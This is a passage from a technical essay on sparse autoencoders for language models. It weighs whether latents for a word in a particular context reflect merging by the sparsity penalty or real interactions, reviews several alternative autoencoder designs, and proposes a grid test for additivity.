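The same study found that autoencoders favour stronger features. In the same attention head, the vectors for the name that occurs once were slightly longer than those for the repeated name, and the model used both. With the most successful settings, the autoencoders had a reasonably good latent for 85% of the names that occur once and only 10% of the repeated names. When the researchers weakened the vectors for the name that occurs once, latents for the repeated name appeared. A model may therefore have a separate feature for the context even when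 the autoencoder has no latent for it.

### What trained autoencoders actually learn

Arguments based on the L1 penalty show which dictionary has the lowest loss, but training may not find it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested whether it does, using 256 artificial features stored in 64 dimensions. Some features could occur only alongside a partner, as in Chanin and colleagues' toy model. A theoretical result shows that the best dictionary for such a pair has one latent for the common feature and one for the combination.

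None of 200 trained autoencoders contained such a merged latent, and none recovered the full set of true features. The autoencoders reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but the typical feature's best match had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7. Plascencia tried training for twice as long at one setting, and it made no difference. Another 3,300 autoencoders, trained in the more usual way, also contained no merged latents, and none recovered all the true features.

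These results make the fact that merging is optimal weaker evidence that an autoencoder has merged features. But the autoencoders in the main experiment used between 23% and 48% of their latents on a typical example, while the public Gemma autoencoders described earlier use less than 1%, so the experiment's autoencoders were poor models of the ones researchers interpret. Plascencia also counted a latent as merged only if it lay very close to a sum of exactly two features. The absence of merges here doesn't outweigh the evidence of absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in language models.

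Peng and colleagues' experiments challenge a different part of the argument, that wider dictionaries always lose general latents. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of about 4,000 had matches in all five wider dictionaries. They also checked whether both broad and narrow categories of word prefixes, places and biological species had latents. At every level, the best match was in one of the two widest dictionaries, and some broad latents that had faded at intermediate widths came back. If this carries over to activations at single tokens, a wide dictionary could contain good latents for "the" and for physics as well as for specific combinations. The experiments don't show this, because they used nested categories, and a word and its context aren't nested.

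### Evidence that both accounts predict

Agreement between training runs seems at first to favour real combined features. Bricken and colleagues compared the dictionaries for the two one-layer models mentioned earlier. The activations of the typical latent in the first dictionary had a correlation of 0.72 with those of its closest match in the second. The figure for the models' neurons was 0.46, so the latents were more reproducible than the neurons.

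But we would expect this agreement on either account. Both autoencoders could find a feature for "the in physics" if both models had learned one. If the models had instead learned separate features for "the" and physics, the autoencoders would still tend to merge the same common pairs, because they would face the same penalty and the same word frequencies. Makelov and colleagues found that even the meaningless latents for the order of the names were more similar than chance across different random starting points and training sets.

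The control with shuffled weights is more informative, though it addresses a narrower question. The autoencoder for the shuffled model still learned latents for single tokens, but the researchers could make little sense of the rest. Some of these were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as LaTeX or computer code.

This shows that word frequencies and the autoencoder's training are not enough to produce the rich set of interpretable latents found in the real model. Those latents also depend on something the model learned.

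The shuffled-weights control doesn't show that the model learned combinations, because shuffling destroys any learned feature for physics along with any for "the in physics". An autoencoder that merges learned features would have nothing to merge in the shuffled model, so it would fail to produce clear token-in-context latents there. A fairer test of merging would use a control that keeps the separate features but leaves out the combinations, such as artificial data made by adding word and context vectors.

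### How far the argument goes

The argument shows that an autoencoder can contain a latent for "the in physics" even if the language model has no such feature, but not that the model lacks one. It also can't explain the neurons for "die" described earlier, which Elhage and colleagues found without an autoencoder.

Merging would also happen if the model did have an interaction. Suppose the activation at "the" in physics is $u + v + w$, where $w$ is an extra direction of length 0.5 at right angles to the other two. Three separate latents would have a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, while one combined latent would have a penalty of 1.5. Combining them reduces the penalty by 1, compared with 0.59 for the pure sum, so training favors a single latent even more strongly.

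The combined latent would be active on the same tokens in both cases, so we can't tell from its examples whether $w$ exists. The latent's decoder direction would differ by only about 19 degrees. To detect that difference, a researcher would need good estimates of the model's directions for "the" and for physics, which a dictionary that has merged them may not provide.

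## Results from autoencoders built to separate words from contexts

If merging comes from the way researchers train sparse autoencoders, another method should be able to recover "the" and physics separately from the same language model. Five published designs could do this. One takes apart the decoder directions of a finished autoencoder, and the other four change the training or the decoder. Most were meant for broader problems. To see what each should do with "the" in physics, we can reuse the √2 construction, in which the activation is $u + v$, and the version with an extra direction $w$ of length 0.5.

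### Taking decoder directions apart

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* introduced the meta-autoencoder. This is a sparse autoencoder whose training data are the decoder directions of another autoencoder, instead of a model's activations. It approximates each decoder direction $d_i$ as a sum of a few learned directions $e_j$, called meta-latents:

$$d_i \approx b + m_{i1} e_1 + m_{i2} e_2 + \dots$$

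Most of the weights $m_{ij}$ are zero. The design assumes that a merged latent's direction is roughly the sum of its parts, and that the parts recur in many other latents.

The researchers decomposed a dictionary of 49,152 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small into 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system split into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

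To check whether such splits make sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with that of the closest latent in the ordinary autoencoder and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse.

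The meta-autoencoder should work perfectly on a merged latent from a pure sum, because the direction $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ is 0.71 times "the" plus 0.71 times physics. A meta-latent for "the" would account for half of the direction's squared length in every context. If the code were strictly local and "the" in a hundred contexts had a hundred directions at right angles, their average would have a cosine similarity of 0.1 with each, so a shared meta-latent for "the" could account for only 1% of each direction's squared length.

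A meta-autoencoder could therefore tell these two codes apart if researchers applied it to the hundred latents for "the" that Bricken and colleagues found. The published examples, such as Einstein, rugby and Android, are latents for concepts with many associations, and none is specific to a common word in one kind of text. Their meta-latents show that a dictionary contains reusable parts, but they don't show that word and context are among those parts.

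The method is also too imprecise to detect a small interaction. If the activation at "the" in physics text is $u + v + w$, then the interaction $w$ makes up 11% of the squared length of the merged direction. The meta-autoencoder explained 55% of the variation among decoder directions, and the unexplained 45% is about four times as large as the interaction's share.

The same researchers also moved latents from wider dictionaries into narrower ones. A latent carried new information if adding it lowered the narrower dictionary's reconstruction error, and repeated something already there if the error rose. When they compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the wider dictionary had no close match in the narrower one, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". Other latents each resembled several in the narrower dictionary, which the researchers took as a sign of merging.

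To sort large numbers of latents, they classed a GPT-2 latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the narrower dictionary was below 0.7. In our example, the merged latent's similarity with the latent for "the" is 0.71 if it is a pure sum and 0.67 if it includes the extra direction $w$. The 0.7 cut-off happens to fall between these values, but the margin is far too small to detect interactions in real dictionaries.

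### Nested dictionaries

Another approach is to prevent general latents from disappearing in the first place. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next like Russian dolls. If the dictionaries contain the first $m_1$, $m_2$ and so on up to $m_n$ latents, the loss adds up their reconstruction errors:

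$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m_k} \rVert^2 + \alpha L_{\mathrm{aux}}.$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m_k}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_k$ latents alone, and $L_{\mathrm{aux}}$ is the extra term that keeps latents in use. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct every activation without the later latents, which favours general latents early in the list and specific ones later.

The √2 construction shows why this discourages merging. Suppose the latents for "the" and physics form the smallest dictionary, and the combined latent comes later. If the two general latents switch off at "the" in physics, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing there and has a squared error of 2. With $\lambda = 0.1$, as in the previous section, merging lowers the L1 penalty by only about 0.06, so the added error is more than 30 times the reduction in the penalty.

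But this protection works only if the combined latent is outside the smallest dictionary. If all three latents are in it, they can share the reconstruction exactly as they would in an ordinary autoencoder. A latent for a combination as common as "the" in physics could plausibly be in the smallest dictionary. One version of the method reduces this problem by choosing new dictionary sizes at random for each training batch, so that earlier latents sometimes have to reconstruct the input without slightly later ones.

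Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on a tree of artificial features similar to those Chanin and colleagues used. An ordinary autoencoder again showed absorption, while the Matryoshka autoencoder kept the general latents active and recovered the true directions almost exactly.

The same problem appeared in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and names like "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the matching latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent.

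Bussmann and colleagues report much less absorption and slightly worse reconstruction than with ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, at an average of 40 active latents per token. They also report less merging, measured by how closely each decoder direction resembled its nearest neighbour. This measure is sensible because merged latents for "the in physics" and "a in physics" share the physics direction and so have a cosine similarity of 0.5. But real features can also have similar directions, so a high value doesn't prove that latents have merged.

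These results are further evidence that autoencoder training causes some of the absorption, but they reveal less about "the" in physics. In the tree, each specific feature has one parent and always occurs with it. "The in physics" has two parents, the word and the context, and each often occurs without the other. A Matryoshka autoencoder may keep general latents for the word and the context and still learn a later latent for the pair. If the language model only adds the word and context features, that later latent is redundant, but it could still reduce the reconstruction error if the general latents reconstruct the sum imperfectly.

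The method also does not produce one definitive list of features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that the loss does not guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

### A lookup vector for every token

*Tokenized SAEs* takes the most direct approach to the word's contribution. The researchers had noticed that many latents in a public autoencoder for GPT-2 Small did little except rebuild common tokens, and they estimated the share at between 35% and 45%. They therefore gave the decoder a table with one learned vector $\ell(t)$ for each token $t$:

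$$\hat{x} = b_d + \ell(t) + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m.$$

The encoder stays the same. The lookup vector doesn't count towards the number of active latents. It serves as $a(t)$, the word's separate contribution in the formula $\mu + a(t) + b(c) + w(t,c)$, leaving the latents to represent the context and any interaction.

This changes whether merging reduces the sum of latent values. At "the" in a physics text, the lookup table can supply $u$, which leaves only $v$. A general physics latent can then supply $v$ with the same latent value as a special latent for "the" in physics. The table below compares the sum when the dictionary keeps its parts separate with the sum when one latent covers everything that the lookup vector doesn't.

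| Model's activation | Lookup table | Separate latents | One latent for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u + v$ | no | 2 | 1.41 |
| $u + v$ | yes | 1 | 1 |
| $u + v + w$ | no | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| $u + v + w$ | yes | 1.5 | 1.12 |

When a lookup table supplies the word's contribution, a latent for the word-context pair makes the autoencoder's code sparser only if the model has an interaction between the word and the context. This also holds when sparsity means the number of active latents, as in a TopK autoencoder. A token-in-context latent in a tokenized autoencoder is therefore better evidence for an interaction than one in an ordinary autoencoder.

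The lookup table made training much faster. In layers 5 to 11 of GPT-2 Small, tokenized autoencoders reached the final results of ordinary ones 6 to 10 times sooner. In layer 8, they reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active latents. The advantage also appeared in the larger Pythia-1.4B. In layer 12, replacing the model's activations with the tokenized autoencoder's reconstructions raised prediction loss by 4.5%, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary autoencoder, though both had only brief training.

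Such gains show that a fixed vector for each token describes a large part of the activation in every context. The researchers found more direct evidence by comparing the activation at the end of a prompt with the model's activations for single tokens. Even in Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the closest match was the prompt's own last token, or a near-identical one, more than 20% of the time. This would be surprising if each word had an unrelated direction in every context.

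Fewer than 5% of the latents in the tokenized autoencoders responded to any token presented alone. The researchers also scored 20 latents from each autoencoder by hand for complexity, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK autoencoders, though the researchers warn that the sample is small.

Among the first 25 latents in one tokenized autoencoder, the researchers found only one with an overall theme, movie storylines. Many of the others respond to short sequences, such as "feet" or "degrees" after a number, or "a" and "the" after punctuation. The autoencoder still gains from merging neighbouring words because a table indexed by the current token can't supply the preceding token's contribution.

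The researchers describe latent 6913 in the same autoencoder as a comma inside parentheses. The lookup table already supplies a vector for the comma, so if the model just added "comma" and "inside parentheses", a general latent for parentheses should be enough. The autoencoder still has a latent for this pair, which suggests that the model does something more specific with it.

The evidence is weak, though, because it is a short label in a list the researchers call cherry-picked. The latent might also respond to other tokens in parentheses. It might also depend on the text that usually comes before a comma in parentheses, such as the author's name in a citation.

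The lookup table may also supply only part of a token's direction. *Tokenized SAEs* reports that the final size of the lookup vectors depended on their size at the start of training, and that some starting sizes led to worse results. If a lookup vector supplied only 60% of the comma's direction, separate latents for the remaining 40% and for parentheses would have values adding up to 1.4, whereas one merged latent would need only 1.08. Some incentive to merge them would therefore remain even if the model had no interaction between the two. To rule this out, researchers could fix each lookup vector at the token's average activation across contexts, weighting the contexts equally, before training the latents.

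### Latents that last from one token to the next

A lookup table uses the known token to separate out the word. Context has no such label, but it usually changes more slowly than the word does. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, used this difference to find latents for context without telling the autoencoder what any text was about.

They divided the latents into a high-level group, with 20% of the dictionary, and a low-level group with the rest. As in a Matryoshka autoencoder, the high-level latents have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own. The low-level latents then supply what is missing. The full loss is

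$$L = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_{\mathrm{high}} \rVert^2 + \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_{\mathrm{all}} \rVert^2 + \alpha L_{\mathrm{contr}}.$$

The last term compares the high-level latent values $z_t$ at one token with those at the token before it. For text $i$ in a batch of $N$ texts, its main part is

$$-\log \frac{\exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})},$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity. This is small when the high-level latents at neighbouring tokens of one text resemble each other more than they resemble those of other texts. Comparing different texts matters because otherwise the autoencoder could satisfy the requirement by giving the high-level latents the same values everywhere.

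Bhalla and colleagues trained these autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents and an average of 20 active per token. They then used the latents at each token of some exam questions to try to predict the question's subject, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. The temporal autoencoder's latents predicted subject and question much better than those of ordinary and Matryoshka autoencoders, and predicted part of speech as well or nearly as well. Its high-level latents grouped tokens by subject and question, while its low-level latents grouped them by part of speech.

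The autoencoders only partly separated words from contexts. One measure is the largest change in each latent between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation. For Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.10 for the high-level latents, 0.15 for the low-level latents, and 0.13 for an ordinary autoencoder. Some overlap is to be expected, because the contrastive term penalizes high-level latents for changing with the current word, but the reconstruction term still rewards them for representing it.

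The temporal autoencoder reconstructed Gemma's activations almost as well as the ordinary one, explaining 75% of their variation compared with 76%. This supports the view that context makes its own contribution, which stays similar as the words change. If every combination of word and context had an unrelated direction, no latent could represent physics across many words without a large loss of accuracy.

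However, the result is also compatible with an interaction. The low-level group could contain latents for particular words in particular contexts. In addition, a quarter of the variation remains unexplained, and interactions that neither autoencoder describes could account for much of it.

The method assumes that context persists across tokens, which holds better for a topic like physics than for some other contexts. Bhalla and colleagues give an example of the narrow latents they wanted to avoid, a latent in a public Gemma autoencoder for "The" at the start of a sentence. This is a token-in-context latent, but its context lasts for only one token, so a loss that favours persistence can't separate that context from the word. Being inside parentheses or quotation marks is an intermediate case, because it can last for two words or for a paragraph.

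Persistence can also be misleading. When the researchers joined unrelated texts, some high-level latents stayed active after the subject changed. They suggest that the model may still be carrying information from the earlier text. This is possible, but the latents may also have stayed active because the training favors latents that change slowly.

The balance between word and context in an autoencoder's dictionary depends partly on which tokens the researcher chooses to compare. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one from the preceding 25, instead of the one immediately before it, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 11 percentage points and accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10. Both figures are for Pythia-160M, with probes that used only five latents.

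For the comparison with Matryoshka autoencoders, the researchers joined a Latin passage from Newton, a genetics question and an English translation of the Bhagavad Gita. The most active Matryoshka latents did not distinguish the three texts, and one of them was labeled "The word 'the'". Nested training should preserve general latents like this one, although the label is machine-written and may be too broad.

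### Adding products to the decoder

The designs so far all reconstruct an activation by adding vectors. If the model has an interaction between two features, they can represent it only with another latent. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, let the decoder multiply latent values as well:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i z_i d_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, g_{ijk}.$$

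Latents $i$ and $j$ add the vector $b_{ij}$ when both are active, and latents $i$, $j$ and $k$ add $g_{ijk}$ when all three are active. With $\lambda_2 = \lambda_3 = 0$, this is an ordinary autoencoder. In the model with $u + v + w$, latents for "the" and physics could supply $u$ and $v$, and their product could supply $w$. The dictionary would then describe the interaction without a latent for the pair.

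A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, far too many for each to have a vector of its own. PolySAE therefore builds them from a small number of shared directions $c_r$:

$$b_{ij} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} U_{ir}\, U_{jr}\, c_r.$$

Each latent has $R$ learned numbers $U_{i1}, \dots, U_{iR}$, with $R = 64$ for GPT-2 Small and 128 for the other models. Every term has the same form as the shared interaction $p(t)\,q(c)\,d$ described earlier, so the design assumes that many pairs use the same few extra directions. The design resembles Smolensky's tensor products, but it adds the products to a sum instead of replacing the sum with them. The extra terms increase the size of the GPT-2 autoencoder by about 3%.

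The sum over pairs also includes each latent paired with itself. The resulting $z_i^2$ term lets a latent's contribution change direction as the latent becomes stronger, even without any interaction between word and context. An improvement over the ordinary decoder therefore might not come from combinations of different features.

#### Probing and reconstruction

Koromilas and colleagues compared 12 pairs of autoencoders, covering four language models and three training methods. For each, they picked the single latent that best separated two classes of text, then measured how well it classified new examples. The tasks included identifying the language of a text, the subject of a news story and the profession described in a biography. They scored performance with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected.

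| Language model | Average F1, ordinary decoder | Average F1, with products | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 |

The average gain is about 8 points. Most of these tasks concern properties of a whole text, so the result suggests that single PolySAE latents represent context more reliably. Koromilas and colleagues propose that the products absorb variation that would otherwise split a latent into versions for different contexts. We would expect this if token-in-context latents were making up for the lack of an interaction term.

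But the gain is smallest in the largest model, and with TopK training on Gemma-2-2B it is only 0.7 points. PolySAE also changes how the autoencoder learns its ordinary decoder directions, which could affect the scores on its own. For example, requiring the columns of $U$ to be at right angles to each other raised the score on GPT-2 Small from 75.0 to 77.9. Testing a version with the same constraints but no products would show how much the products contribute.

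The ordinary scores also conflict with Bussmann and colleagues' report that Matryoshka autoencoders are better for probing. In Koromilas and colleagues' comparison, Matryoshka autoencoders without products never had a higher average score than the other two types. The two groups used different settings, so this doesn't refute the earlier result. But the advantage of general latents may depend on details of training.

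The reconstruction results don't clearly support interactions. Adding the products raised the reconstruction error in seven of the 12 comparisons, lowered it in three, all with Matryoshka training, and left it unchanged to two decimal places in two. PolySAE is equivalent to an ordinary autoencoder when the products are set to zero, so with perfect training its error could never be higher. The increases must therefore reflect imperfect training, and they don't show that interactions are absent. But if interactions made up a large part of the activations, we would expect a decoder that could represent them to fit consistently better.

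#### Interactions and frequency

The researchers also tested whether the products just reflect which latents tend to occur together. In GPT-2 Small, they compared the length of each pair's vector, $\lambda_2 b_{ij}$, with the number of tokens on which both latents were active. The correlation was 0.06. For an ordinary autoencoder, the correlation between the latents' covariance and their co-occurrence was 0.82.

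The low correlation is some evidence that the products aren't just another way of merging common pairs. A sparsity penalty most strongly favors merging the pairs that occur most often, so if the products did only that, their strengths should have followed co-occurrence more closely. However, random strengths would also have a correlation near zero, so this result doesn't show that the products are meaningful.

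The contrast with 0.82 adds little, because covariance measures how latent values vary together in the data and so largely reflects co-occurrence by definition, whereas the strength of a product is a learned property of the decoder. Some pairs could have strong products without ever being active together. Those products would have no effect on any reconstruction.

To check whether the products make sense, Koromilas and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate 70,000 of the pairs whose strength was more than negligible. It scored 12% of them above 0.9 out of 1. In one example, latents for "star" and "coffee" interact at "Starbucks". In another, a latent for surgery and one for transgender topics interact at "surgery" in a passage about gender reassignment.

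The surgery example more closely matches a word in a context, but the context changes what kind of surgery the passage is about. Like the neurons for "die", the example therefore provides little evidence about "the" in physics.

#### The steering test

Koromilas and colleagues then tried to steer what GPT-2 Small writes. They chose 27 combinations, each with a target. For example, the target for Canada and oil was the Keystone pipeline. With 12 prompts for each combination, they added $\alpha(d_i + d_j)$ to the residual stream in layer 8 and checked how highly the model ranked the target as the next token. Compared with no steering, PolySAE's directions improved the target's rank in 230 of 324 cases and worsened it in three. PolySAE's directions did better than the ordinary autoencoder's for 21 of the 27 combinations.

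The researchers added $d_i$ and $d_j$, the ordinary decoder directions of two separate latents, but never $b_{ij}$, the vector for their interaction. The experiment therefore doesn't test the product term, although the paper presents it as evidence that the learned interaction directions influence the model. It shows that PolySAE learned more useful directions for the parts. The combinations came from examples that PolySAE had found, which may also have helped.

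Adding one direction for Canada and another for oil made "Keystone" more likely, which if anything shows that a sum of separate directions can have a combined effect. GPT-2's later layers could have computed the combination from the two directions. Adding $b_{ij}$ alone, and then together with $d_i + d_j$, would test whether the interaction has an effect of its own.

The researchers also estimated a direction for each combination from 20 sentences that contained it and 20 that didn't. PolySAE's sum had an average cosine similarity of 0.37 with this direction, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary autoencoder. At a similarity of 0.37, the sum accounts for only about 14% of the direction's squared length. The rest could include an interaction, features missing from the sum, and noise from the small sample.

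### What each design could reveal

The designs differ in how they should handle "the" in a physics text if the model only adds representations of the word and the context, and if it also represents an interaction between the two.

| Design | If the model only adds | If there is an interaction | Main limit on the published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-autoencoder | The merged direction splits into "the" and physics | Part of the direction is left over | About 45% of the variation is unexplained, and the examples are not token-in-context latents |
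| Matryoshka | General latents stay on, and a latent for the pair is unnecessary | General latents stay on, and a later latent can supply the rest | The tests concern specific features with one parent, not pairs |
| Tokenized | A general physics latent is enough | A latent for the pair saves active latents | The lookup vectors may be incomplete, and the best example is one label |
| Temporal | Physics appears among the high-level latents | Physics still appears there, and the interaction can go to the low-level group | The tests measure context and part of speech, not pairs |
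| PolySAE | The product of "the" and physics is unnecessary | The product can supply the interaction | Reconstruction doesn't consistently improve, and the steering test leaves the product out |

Successfully separating word from context can therefore rule out a strictly local code, but it can't show that the interaction is zero. A researcher could see the difference between a pure sum and a sum with an interaction directly in the dictionary only with the tokenized and polynomial designs.

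An autoencoder could combine several of these ideas by using a lookup table for the word's contribution $a(t)$, persistent latents for the context's contribution $b(c)$, and products between the two for the interaction $w(t,c)$. Researchers could train it with and without the products to measure how much they improve the reconstruction of "the" in contexts left out of training. Unlike a separate latent for each word-context pair, shared products could still help in those contexts, because their vectors depend on parts learned from other combinations.

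## Testing whether a combination has a direction of its own

The interaction term $w(t,c)$ is a property of the model's activations, so researchers can measure it without an autoencoder. They can record activations for several common words in several kinds of text, average them for each combination of word and text, and measure how far the averages depart from a sum of word and context contributions. They can then check whether the autoencoder's token-in-context latents reflect that departure or only the sum.

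Houghton and colleagues ran the closest published version of the first part, on words that can be nouns or verbs and on nouns that can be subjects or objects. The second part is mostly a proposal.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Build a grid of words and contexts | Published for grammatical classes; the grid with parentheses, quotation marks and mathematics is a proposal |
| Average each cell, fit the sum and correct for noise | Published |
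| Compare the interaction with context-dependent variation alone | Proposal |
| Predict cells left out of the fit | Published for sums; adding shared interactions is a proposal |
| Sort latents by how often they are active in each cell | Proposal |
| Compare decoder directions with the interaction | Proposal |
| Train the autoencoder on additive activations | Published for toy data; the realistic version is a proposal |

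### Earlier measurements of additivity

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's activation changes with its context. One measure, self-similarity, is the average cosine similarity between a word's activations in different contexts. Ethayarajh adjusted each value for the average similarity between random words in the same model, because a self-similarity of 0.95 shows that context matters a good deal if that average is 0.99. Even after this adjustment, self-similarity can't show whether a model represents a word and its context as one feature or several. It falls whenever context changes the activation, including when a given context adds the same vector to every word's activation.

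*Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) proposes a measure that comes closer, called tree reconstruction error. A researcher chooses a rule for combining parts, such as addition, and finds the vectors for the parts that best reproduce the model's real vectors under that rule. The error is the distance that remains. Fitting $\mu + a(t) + b(c)$ is a simple case. Andreas warns that researchers have to restrict the rule in advance, because an arbitrary rule could reproduce any representation and make the result trivial.

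*Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) applied this measure to phrases. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) compared embeddings, which represent a whole phrase with one vector. In models from Google and Mistral, the vector for "red ball" was almost as close to the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" as it was to the vector for "red-colored ball". Addition is a good approximation here, but a high similarity doesn't rule out an interaction. If the sum has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the real vector, about 4% of the real vector's squared length is still unexplained.

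In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) used a stricter check, predicting the vectors for attribute combinations left out of the fit. Adding the attributes' vectors gave better predictions later in training and in deeper layers, though the predictions got worse at the top of the model.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found an interaction in a model's outputs. It tried to describe the log-probability of a correct answer as the sum of one term for the fact and another for the task, but a statistical test rejected this sum at every training checkpoint. This doesn't settle how activations work, because log-probabilities include the softmax total, which isn't additive even when the logits are. With enough data, a test will also reject a sum that is wrong by a trivial amount, so the size of the interaction is more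 informative than its statistical significance.

### The grid

The rows of the proposed grid are 20 common words, such as "the", "of", "for" and "with", and the columns are four contexts. Each cell contains 200 occurrences of one word in one context, which makes 16,000 activations.

| Word | Plain text | Parentheses | Quotation marks | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | late because of the rain | (mainly because of the rain) | "it was because of the rain" | the square of the radius |
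| "for" | they waited for hours | (they had waited for hours) | "we waited for hours" | this holds for every integer |

Parentheses and quotation marks provide the clear boundaries and stable word meanings discussed earlier. Mathematics is closer to the latents that started the debate, but the comparison is less controlled.

In 41,095 annotated English sentences, Houghton and colleagues found 78 word forms that occurred at least ten times both as a noun and as a verb, and 49 nouns that occurred at least ten times both as a subject and as an object. They treated "walk" and "walking" as separate forms, because combining them would have meant comparing different tokens.

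### Differences that resemble an interaction

The same problem arises with parentheses. Many tokenizers include a preceding space in a word's token, so "because the" contains the token " the", whereas "(the" contains "the" without a space, and the two tokens have different starting vectors. If the plain-text cell used one token and the parentheses cell used the other, the measured effect of parentheses would include the difference between these vectors. That difference probably varies from word to word, so some of it would count as interaction. Capital letters cause a similar problem at the start of a quotation. The simplest solution is to use only lower-case words with a preceding space.

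A word straight after an opening bracket also has a different previous token from the same word in plain text, and nearby words strongly influence activations. According to *Tokenized SAEs*, an activation in GPT-2 Small computed from only the last three tokens is generally close to the activation for the full text. A researcher should therefore choose words at least three tokens inside the parentheses and match the two preceding tokens across contexts. For example, if "of" comes before 30% of the plain-text instances of "the", it should come before 30% of the parenthetical ones.

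Houghton and colleagues used a correction instead of matching. They used words outside their study to fit a linear map that predicts a token's activation from that of the token before it. They then applied the map to the tokens before the words they studied. It reproduced only 8% to 21% of the interaction in the deepest layer, and a non-linear map did no better. In models trained on a small corpus, however, the share reached 44% a quarter of the way through the layers. The correction could also miss information that attention brings directly from tokens further back, so matching is safer.

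The examples also need to be matched for position in the text. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* reports that on web text, the magnitude of the position component relative to the centred activations averaged 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Llama 2. If some words in parentheses tend to occur later in a passage than others, a grid for GPT-2 could show a large interaction caused by position rather than by parentheses.

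In mathematics, a word's meaning may change along with its context. "Mean", "normal" and "field" all have technical senses, and "a" can be a variable. Restricting the grid to function words mostly avoids this problem, but the surrounding vocabulary still differs. The examples for the other three contexts can come from the same documents, so a researcher should first run the test on those alone. An interaction that appears only after mathematics is added would be harder to interpret.

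Layer normalisation, which rescales an activation before a layer reads it, can create an interaction from a pure sum. Suppose that "the" is (1, 0, 0), "of" is (0, 3, 0), and parentheses add (0, 0, 1) to both. Rescaling every vector to length 1 gives these results:

| Word | Plain text | Parentheses |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | (1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0.71) |
| "of" | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.95, 0.32) |

After normalisation, parentheses seem to affect "the" more than twice as strongly as they affect "of", because the same addition makes up a larger part of the shorter vector for "the". Researchers should therefore measure the residual stream before normalisation, then repeat the test afterwards to see what later layers receive.

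Rescaling changes only how much of each existing direction is present, so any interaction it creates must be made up of the directions for the average activation, the words and the contexts. Houghton and colleagues found that between 76% and 89% of the noun-verb interaction in the deepest layer lay outside the word and class directions. This suggests that rescaling does not account for the whole interaction, although they did not include the average activation among those directions. The part outside also matters most for whether a combination has a direction of its own, because the rest strengthens or weakens directions that the model already uses.

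### Correcting for noise

After averaging the activations in each cell and fitting $\mu + a(t) + b(c)$, a researcher can measure the interaction by adding up the squared lengths of what remains:

$$S_w = \sum_{t,c} \lVert \bar{x}(t,c) - \mu - a(t) - b(c) \rVert^2.$$

This will be above zero even for a pure sum, because every cell average contains some random error. Let $n$ be the number of occurrences per cell and $\sigma^2$ the variance within a cell, added up over all dimensions. The error in a cell average then has an expected squared length of $\sigma^2/n$. The fit absorbs part of this error, so with $T$ words and $C$ contexts the corrected interaction is

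$$S_w - (T-1)(C-1)\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

For example, if $T = 20$, $C = 4$, $n = 200$ and $\sigma^2 = 60$, the noise is 19 × 3 × 60 / 200 = 17.1, so a raw interaction of 317.1 is corrected to 300. With only 10 occurrences per cell, the noise would be 342, which is more than the interaction.

Houghton and colleagues removed noise differently. They split the occurrences in each cell into two halves, estimated the interaction in each half, and took the dot product of the two estimates instead of squaring one. A real interaction appears in both halves, but the random errors in the two halves are unrelated, so they average out of the dot product.

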